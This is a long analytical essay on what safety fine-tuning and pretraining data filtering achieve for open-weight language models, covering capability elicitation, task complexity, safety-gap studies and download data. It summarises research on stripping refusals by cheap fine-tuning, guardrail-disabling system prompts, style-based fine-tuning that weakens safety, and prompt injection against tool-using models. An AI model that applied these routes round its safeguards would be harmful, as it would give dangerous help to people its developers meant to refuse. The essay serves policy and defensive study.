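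The remaining test is whether a little more training brings out the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions.

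"A little training" can also mean that the model has little to learn from the data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. As a model trains on $n$ examples, they record its loss $\ell_i$ on each example just before it learns from it. They then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model, whose average loss on test data is $L_{\text{test}}$:

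$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

If four training examples take 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and each new example takes 1 bit with the finished model, the excess description length (EDL) is 11 − 4 = 7 bits. Training on random labels gives an EDL of about zero on average, because random labels don't help with new examples.

One example can be enough if the model already has the right rule and only needs to identify it. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and a single demonstration shows which answer is wanted. In experiments on several model families, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. But EDL depends on the training method and doesn't apply to prompts, which involve no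 training.

### The definition of task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, puts prompts and training on the same scale. The scale is the length of the shortest computer program that does a task well enough, measured with and without access to the weights.

A task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs $\mathcal{X}$, a set of possible outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, a probability distribution $p$ that gives how often each input comes up, and a scoring function $S$. For school mathematics, an input $x$ is a word problem and an output $y$ is an answer. $S(x, y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A program $P$ turns each input into an output $P(x)$, and its score is its average over the inputs:

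$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[S(x, P(x))\big].$$

The task complexity at a target score $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program has to be self-contained, so it can't look anything up online. Now let the program also read a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length, and write $P_\theta$ for a program with this access. The complexity given the weights is

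$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The information that the weights contain about the task is the difference between the two:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

This can't be negative by more than a small constant, because a program can always ignore the weights. It also can't be much more than the length of the shortest description of the weights, since a program without access to them could include that description.

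The definition deals with both of the earlier problems. A prompt is part of the program, so a prompt that carries the answers makes the program longer. And because the formula subtracts from $C(T_\delta)$, $I$ is small for any task that a short program could do without the weights. For example, a model may add two-digit numbers perfectly, but its weights contain almost no information about addition in this sense, because a line of ordinary code does the same. So $I$ measures how much shorter a program someone can write with the model than without it, which is closer to what matters for a release than how well the model does the task.

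### How long the programs are

To get numbers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python programs that adapt a model in one of three ways. Some put a prompt before each question. Some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. Others contain an adapter, a set of trained weights that modifies the model while the original weights stay fixed. Python's libraries count as part of the machine, so they add nothing to a program's length.

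The programs use the model itself to compress the text they store. A token to which the model gives probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A demonstration that the model predicts well therefore adds far fewer bits to a program than a prompt full of answers that the model could not have predicted.

The following results are for models at the end of their first stage of pretraining. The mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

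| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 1.2 million bits (about 150 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
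| SmolLM3 3B | Mathematics | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

With a minimal program, no model scored above 29.6% on the mathematics test. The 545-byte program for Olmo3-32B is about as long as a short paragraph, and much of it is ordinary code. In programs that use prompts or training examples, the script alone takes roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, so at most about 1,500 bits of the Olmo3-32B program are compressed text. For comparison, the first stage of Olmo3-7B's pretraining used about 24 terabytes of data.

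Raising the larger model's score from 72.2% to 78.4% required a program about 275 times as long, and even longer programs did not help much. So how much information a model needs for school mathematics depends heavily on the target score.

SmolLM3's 50 billion bits, by contrast, are enough to store a complete set of 3 billion fine-tuned weights at 16 bits each. A program that long would work just as well without access to the original model, so we learn almost nothing from it about how much that model helps.

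Post-training greatly shortened the program needed for good performance. Before it, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. Afterwards, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) had hardly any effect. The models' best scores also rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics. Pretraining had already made good performance possible, since the same methods applied to Olmo3-7B with random weights never scored above 1.1%.

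This comparison probably exaggerates the general effect of post-training, because the post-training data for both models included training material for these same tests. The measurements before post-training were also taken before midtraining, when Olmo 3 Base was trained on instruction data and worked reasoning, so the base model that people can download is probably easier to adapt than these figures suggest.

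### Prompts, training examples and adapters

Prompts gave the best results only among the shortest programs. Programs with training examples did better at medium lengths, and the longest of the best programs all used adapters.

Prompts do well when programs must be short, because a program that uses one needs little besides the model, a few lines of code and a couple of predictable examples. But their gains were modest, and Zhao and colleagues found that adding more demonstrations soon stops helping much. The context window also limits prompt length, though the practical limit in these experiments was the memory of a single graphics processor.

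Fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in one context, because a program can work through thousands of them in small batches. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried up to 32,768 examples before moving to the full dataset. Each example makes the program longer, though, and the full mathematics dataset comes to about 30 million bits.

An adapter stores the result of training instead of the examples, so it can draw on the full dataset without including any of it. Its length depends on how many numbers it contains, and ordinary adapters are large. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum for the most common kind at about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion weights, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each. To save space, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a version that learns to drop some parameters and store others less precisely.

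These boundaries depend on the methods tried, and better methods could move them. Morris and colleagues built an adapter with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread their effect across the whole network. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this adapter got 91% on the same mathematics test after reinforcement learning, compared with 83% after supervised fine-tuning with equally few parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer trained parameters because a reward only marks an answer as right or wrong, while a worked example also contains many irrelevant details.

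The result is less dramatic than the 26-byte figure suggests. The figure leaves out the code, the model was already an assistant, and the training used all 7,500 training problems. The paper also gives the model's accuracy before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain could be 15 points or less than 4. Still, the result shows that an adapter can be very short.

Which part of a model is trained also matters. Chen and colleagues had treated whatever a new last layer could recover as the superficial part of post-training. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the last layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Even a change to one layer can take a lot of information to describe.

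### Comparing two releases

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the measure to open-weight safety. If the weights contain little information about a harmful task, publishing them does not make that task easier.

Two harmless tasks with invented numbers show how this would work. The first is to turn written knitting patterns into correct stitch charts 90% of the time. The second is to list the codes of all 2,000 lockers at a swimming pool, where each code is a random four-digit number. Each code takes about 13.3 bits, so the full list takes about 27,000 bits. The table gives program lengths in bits.

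| Task | No model | Base model | Assistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knitting charts | 20,000,000 | 80,000 | 6,000 |
| Locker codes | 27,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |

Neither model contains any information about the locker codes, however well it can talk about lockers. For that task, publishing the weights changes nothing.

For the knitting charts, the base model contains 19,920,000 bits of information and the assistant model contains 19,994,000. By this measure, a developer that publishes the base model and keeps the assistant private withholds less than 0.4% of what the assistant would have provided.

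But the user of the base model has to supply 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes), while the user of the assistant needs only 6,000. Someone who can collect examples and run a fine-tuning script may barely notice the difference, but it may determine whether the model is useful to someone who can only type a question. The remaining length $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is therefore at least as relevant to a release as the information $I$, and a developer should look at both.

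Suppose the developer had trained the assistant to decline questions about knitting. The assistant would then need a program longer than 6,000 bits, because the program would also have to get past the refusals. If the base model were also public, users could pick whichever model needed the shorter program.

The comparison with no model at all is also unrealistic once similar weights are public. If an older model $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is already available, a better estimate of what a new model $\theta_{\text{new}}$ adds would be

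$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{old}}) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{old}}, \theta_{\text{new}}).$$

If the older model had already brought the knitting task down to 85,000 bits, the new base model would save only 5,000 more. Search engines and books matter for the same reason. People can use them, but under the definition the program without a model cannot.

### Limits of the measure

Nobody can fill in the knitting table with exact figures for a real task, because task complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can work it out for every task. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish running.

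Experiments therefore give only upper bounds. Finding a 4,358-bit program proves that the shortest one is no longer than that, but a much shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining stored examples with a few trained parameters and did not get shorter programs. They don't know whether their estimates are already close to the minimum or the method was poor.

Upper bounds can show that a task is easy with the weights, but not that it is hard. If the best known program for a harmful task is 50 million bits long, someone may find a much shorter one after the weights are public.

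The complexity without a model, $C(T_\delta)$, is even harder to estimate. Few people would try to write a program that solves word problems without a language model, and a failed attempt would prove little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore never measured $I$ directly. Someone could show that $I$ is small only by finding a short program that does the task without any model, because $I$ can't be much larger than the length of that program. Developers would most want reassurance about tasks that look difficult without a model, and the measure can't currently provide it.

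Program length also doesn't measure how much computation a program needs. A few extra lines of code can make a model attempt each problem 256 times and return the most common answer, which multiplies the computation required. Fine-tuning a large model needs much more hardware than prompting it, even if the two programs are equally long.

The length also doesn't include the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used up to 395,000 training examples for mathematics and tried many settings. Someone without that data or skill might never find the 545-byte program, but could easily use a copy. Program length is therefore a poor guide to how hard a program is to find, though a better one to how easily others can use it once it has been found.

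## What safety fine-tuning is worth once weights are public

A developer whose model has a dangerous capability can still train the model to decline requests that would use it. There is a simple argument that this is pointless if the developer then publishes the weights:

1. Safety fine-tuning changes a model's dispositions and leaves its capabilities in place.
2. Anyone with the weights can undo it with a modest amount of further training.
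3. If the base model is public too, there is nothing to undo.

All three premises are close to true, but they concern people who control the weights and want harmful help. The conclusion therefore follows only if stopping those people is the sole purpose of safety fine-tuning.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2025) measured the abilities that refusals hide. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares assistant versions of Llama 3, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, each with a copy whose safeguards the researchers had removed.

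They tested knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model knows dangerous things. They counted whichever option the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide the answer. For willingness, they asked 283 open-ended dangerous questions about biology and recorded how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two results:

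$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}.$$

The safety gap is the difference in this product between the stripped model and the original.

Removing the safeguards made no significant difference to accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. But it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, complying much more often than the others even as published. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, the smallest model would score about 0.52 at 95% compliance and the largest about 0.81. The largest scores at most about 0.04 with its safeguards intact.

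The gap widens with size because a bigger model has more knowledge to withhold when it refuses. The raw scores probably understate this, since each question has four options and random guessing would score 25%. After a correction for guessing, the smallest model scores about 40% and the largest about 80%. The original models' scores stayed roughly flat as size increased, so a developer who tested only the published version would see no growth in risk. Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern.

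Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score of 0.81 may be too high, because picking the right option is easier than giving usable instructions and because the product assumes that a model is as competent on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. The score therefore can't be read as the share of answers that would work in practice. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered the models' ratings on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less and a different removal method caused almost no loss.

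*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models that others had already published. These models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The unmodified models complied more often than those in FAR.AI's study, but this may just be because the requests, which included election disinformation and ways around regulations, were milder. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. Both studies suggest that small models can comply as often as large ones once their refusals are removed, while the knowledge behind the answers still depends on size.

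### How little training removes refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that refusals are fragile. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), Qi and colleagues summarise their 2023 experiments. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat respond to most harmful requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cost less than \$0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

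The models also complied with kinds of requests that the ten examples did not cover. Ten examples could not have taught them all that material, so the training must have weakened a general tendency to refuse. This is good evidence for both the premise about dispositions and the premise about cost. Larger models were not much harder to change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than \$200 of computing.

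Researchers have since tried to build tamper resistance into the weights, with limited success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that safety fine-tuning and other post-training methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile training, and that attackers can consistently undo even the methods designed for tamper resistance within several hundred. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used in their tests, 300 steps would cover about 9 million tokens, less than 0.002% of the 550 billion on which they trained their models.

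Newer assessments are no more encouraging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the limit for the best methods at several hundred steps. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, apparently because these methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. They add that nobody has yet shown that tamper-resistant training works in frontier models.

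Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. O'Brien and colleagues instead propose keeping hazardous text out of pretraining, though *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes their evidence that this makes a model harder to tamper with.

Closed models share the weakness if customers can fine-tune them, as the GPT-3.5 result showed. Still, a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the data, test the result and close the account. These checks are imperfect (Stanford HAI reports that screening the training examples for harmful content was not enough), but nobody can perform them on a downloaded copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far when it uses the shared weakness to argue that restricting the distribution of weights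 leaves the main vulnerability in place.

### When the base model is public too

The premise about base models is true, but it adds less to the argument than one might expect. Someone who wants harmful help from a public model can prompt the base version or use the assistant version with its refusals removed. The modified assistant will usually be more useful because it keeps what post-training added, such as better reasoning and steadier behaviour over many turns. People who don't know how to remove the refusals can download a copy from someone who has.

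A public base model therefore adds another way around a safeguard that was already easy to bypass. It may matter more to somebody who wants to train their own assistant from the start. FAR.AI's results don't show how the two routes compare, because the researchers tested only assistant models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, says the tools may need adapting for base models.

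Surveys of "uncensored" models sometimes count base models that never had safeguards together with models that had them removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The earliest include GPT-J, an old base model that never had refusals to remove, so the total overstates how many models have lost their safeguards.

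### What people download

If most people use open-weight models as published, safety fine-tuning still shapes most conversations with them. Download counts are the best available evidence of whether they do. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the ten most downloaded models in each size class on Hugging Face as of 23 May 2026. The table shows downloads, in millions, for models from those lists.

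| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.4 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not in the top ten (under 30.2) | 152.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 | 3.9 |

The assistant version usually has more downloads, sometimes many more, but base models clearly have more than a specialist audience. The 405B base model's 20.6 million downloads can't mean anything like 20.6 million users, because the model takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and few people own hardware that could run it.

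Hugging Face download counts don't measure how many people use each version of a model. The site counts any request for a model's files as a download, so automated tests and repeated requests inflate the numbers, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may count only once. For example, a popular program for running models automatically downloads an old Meta model to test itself, although hardly anyone uses it (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*).

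The best count of modified versions comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the company 10a Labs. It identifies 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. Uploads of such models peaked at 1,077 a month in early 2026.

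The 35 daily uploads that 10a Labs found are a small part of what people do with open weights. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. Even if all 35 daily uploads had been derived from Qwen, they would have made up less than a fifth of its new derivatives, and they were spread across many model families. However, 10a Labs searched largely by keyword, so it would have missed many modified models that aren't labeled as such.

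Hosted services seem to offer very few modified models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models available in October 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Private use is much harder to see because people can run these models on their own computers without an internet connection, as the American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. Most people probably use the published assistants unchanged, but nobody has measured this directly.

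### Whether small costs deter misuse

Having to retrain a model won't deter someone determined to misuse it, but it might deter others. The 10a Labs data offers a rough test of this, because a program released in November 2025 made removing safeguards much easier. In the 22 months before its release, people published about 89 newly modified models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

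This suggests that the effort had deterred people. Newer and better models to modify may explain some of the increase, but the new program accounted for more than half of the output in its first month. The number of new applications that use modified models rose earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links this to software that made the models easier to run. It classified 25% of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

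But the effort of removing safeguards deters only the people who have to do it themselves. Once somebody has published a modified copy, everyone else only has to find and run it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. If removal were harder, fewer people would produce modified models, but this would do little to limit misuse if a few of them kept up with each new release.

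### Harmless fine-tuning

People who adapt an assistant model for their own product inherit its refusals, so they don't have to build their own from scratch. But adapting the model can weaken those refusals. Stanford HAI reports that fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets made models comply with more harmful requests, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) investigated one reason in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions that each asked for a list, and another copy on versions that asked for a poem. Each model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for the style it was trained on. They suggest that the model comes to associate the style with harmless intentions.

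A bakery might fine-tune an assistant on its recipes, all written as numbered lists. The data is harmless and the bakery has no reason to suspect a problem, but the assistant may become less careful whenever someone asks for a list. Xiao and colleagues address this by mixing in a small number of safety examples in the same style as the rest of the data. In tests on three models and six styles, this was the only method they compared that fully preserved the models' safety.

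The bakery would need to know about the problem to apply the remedy. The refusals in a published model are therefore a useful starting point for downstream developers, but they can't assume the refusals will remain after further training. If they started from a base model, they would have to supply all the safety examples themselves.

### A prompt or fine-tuning as the safeguard

URIAL's prompt brought Llama 2's safety scores close to those of Meta's chat versions, at far less cost than post-training. A developer might therefore wonder whether to fine-tune at all. Prompting and fine-tuning differ as safeguards mostly in what other people can do to them.

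| Person | Base model with a safety prompt | Assistant with safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Someone running their own copy | Can delete the prompt in seconds | Has to retrain the model or find a modified copy |
| Customer of a hosted service | Can't delete the prompt, but can add text that works against it | Can't change the weights, but can add text that works against the training |
| Operator of a hosted service | Can rewrite the prompt at any time | Has to retrain the model or switch to another |

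Anyone can delete a prompt without skill or a modified model published by someone else. A safety prompt recommended alongside base weights is therefore more advice than a safeguard. Owners can also use prompts to try to switch off a model's guardrails. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of 175,108 privately run model servers that were open to the internet, found at least 201 with standard system prompts intended to do this. That is about 0.1% of the servers, but SentinelLABS could see only some of the prompts.

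The operator of a hosted service controls the system prompt, and the customer cannot remove it. But a base model, unlike an assistant, has not been trained to treat that prompt differently from the customer's messages, which may make up most of the text.

Long conversations make this worse. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, then after 30 exchanges URIAL's 1,011-token prompt makes up only a tenth of the text the model is continuing. When the context window fills up, the software may also drop the oldest text, including the prompt's description of a careful assistant. Fine-tuning acts through the weights at every token, so its influence doesn't shrink in this way, though Bigelow and colleagues' experiments show that enough examples can shift a fine-tuned assistant as well. Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL was already weaker on the second turn, but they measured answer quality, so how quickly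 a prompted base model's refusals would fade is still unknown.

Prompts do have some advantages. An operator can change the prompt the same day they discover a problem. The bakery could also add a safety prompt to its recipe assistant, which might make up for some of the refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. For a hosted service, it makes sense to use both a safety prompt and safety fine-tuning.

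### Where safety fine-tuning changes outcomes

Safety fine-tuning most helps people who never think about weights. Suppose a teenager using a homework app built on an open-weight model writes that they want to hurt themselves. They won't retrain the model or look for another version, so the reply depends on the model's defaults and whatever the app's maker has added. The training protects them just as well when other people can download the model. A small company may have no filters or safety staff of its own, so the published model's training may be most of the protection its users get.

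Safety fine-tuning can also protect people who run agents. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the servers in its survey advertised the ability to use tools, such as running code or calling other software. This exposes their owners to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The attacker does not control the owner's copy of the weights, so training the model to ignore such instructions could still help. Publishing the weights weakens this defence somewhat, because attackers can practise on their own copies. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can also use open models to look for flaws in similar closed ones.

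Safety fine-tuning prevents some casual misuse, though probably not much. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and someone acting on an angry impulse may give up after a refusal. But a person willing to search for half an hour can find a version with the safeguards removed, and the search becomes easier as more of these versions appear.

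Safety fine-tuning does almost nothing to stop a capable group with a serious plan. Removing the safeguards might cost such a group a few hundred dollars, and it can keep the modified model secret. FAR.AI's results suggest that the protection lost this way grows as models become more knowledgeable. A developer worried about these groups would have to limit the model's capabilities before publishing the weights, or not publish them.

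## Keeping hazardous material out of the training data

If prompts and fine-tuning mostly draw on what a model learned in pretraining, a lasting safeguard has to change what it learns there. Casper and colleagues argue for curating training data on this basis, citing evidence that core knowledge comes from pretraining, including work by Zhou and colleagues and by Raghavendra and colleagues. Anyone with the weights can train away a refusal, but Tse and colleagues point out that no user can reactivate a capability the model never had. A user would have to teach it to the model.

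Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is a safeguard for the base model too, which safety fine-tuning does not change. The aim is to increase the task complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the length of the shortest program that does a harmful task with access to the weights. If the weights lack the necessary facts, the program has to contain them.

### The Deep Ignorance models

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a midtraining mix with more scientific text. These are base models, since the researchers did no instruction tuning afterwards. However, about a sixth of the midtraining mix came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks that was also used to train Olmo 3.

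The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data. About 92% pass at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain hazardous knowledge. The filter drops those above a threshold.

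Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% of the compute needed to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search caught. This version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Using the classifier in midtraining reduced the share of midtraining documents removed to 4.96%.

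Most of what the word search removes is probably harmless. On a set of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share must be lower on the web, where hazardous documents are rarer.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used harmless biology questions like those in FAR.AI's study. Models can score well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the researchers discarded 405 items that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. Another version never shows the model the four options together, and counts the one it assigns the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on either version. The researchers measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests.

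| Filter in pretraining / midtraining | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search / word search | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search / both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages / word search | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. With the options shown, filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the options still contained clues. Filtering hardly changed general ability. But even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped when it got about half of the original questions right.

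### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subjects by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about those subjects. The training went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards.

Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the effect of filtering either. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own recipes or manuals is therefore unlikely to remove the safeguard by accident.

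The 10,000-step run was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two GPUs and using less than 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, and that a better attack might recover more. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The biology test and its document sets belong to a larger collection that cost more than \$200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting such text would hinder an attacker.

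Later work suggests that developers can do more than leave text out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also interrupted ordinary pretraining with steps that raise the loss on the unwanted text, the reverse of what pretraining normally does. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous material. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

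Teaching a model falsehoods worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberately wrong biology to the midtraining data and found no convincing benefit. Fine-tuning filtered models on these documents often raised their scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

All these models are small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which the larger the model, the more filtering reduced its ability on the unwanted subject. That is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion weights. The paper also notes that developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a model of proteins, was trained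 without a large set of viral proteins.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

Suppose a developer had removed every page about limescale from the pretraining data. The model would still answer the prompt about the kettle with a greeting and numbered steps, but the steps would probably be wrong because it hadn't learned that vinegar removes limescale. If the user also pasted in a paragraph from a cleaning guide, the model could turn it into correct steps, since filtering would not have removed its ability to read.

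O'Brien and colleagues found the same with biology. They wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the right research abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

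The main limit of filtering is that a prompt can supply the knowledge that was removed from the training data. This matters particularly for prompt-only use of base models. URIAL's prompt only shows the model how to answer, but a longer prompt can include the missing knowledge too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, accepts a million tokens at once. At URIAL's ratio of words to tokens, that is about 660,000 words, or several long books.

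O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to search for, a person could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That is convincing when the missing piece is a single fact, but less so when somebody has a stack of technical papers and can't follow them, since language models are good at explaining difficult text and applying it to a particular case. With filtering, the user still has to know what to look for and recognise it. A closed-model company can even use the limit to its advantage by giving trusted customers a database of the missing material and keeping it from everyone else.

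### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot, concerned about hacking, removed hazardous material from the training of a model roughly 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues'. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training scaled up. Moonshot traced this to security-related content in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

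Unlike Moonshot, Deep Ignorance filtered the data from the start of pretraining. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the company evidently kept the older model's pretraining, including whatever security text was in the data.

Moonshot used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to compare versions trained with and without the removed material. Constantin (2026) reports the following results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

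| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material removed (the released version) | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the material reduced that gain by only 9.5 points. But the model had three attempts at each task, which can make a loss of reliability look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. That drop is larger, but the model is still very good at these tasks.

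Moonshot wants to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), but it was not trying to make the model incapable. Maier adds that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A test of the released model by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is consistent with this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to do about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three of the simulated computer networks used in the test. Neither model completed the hardest network.

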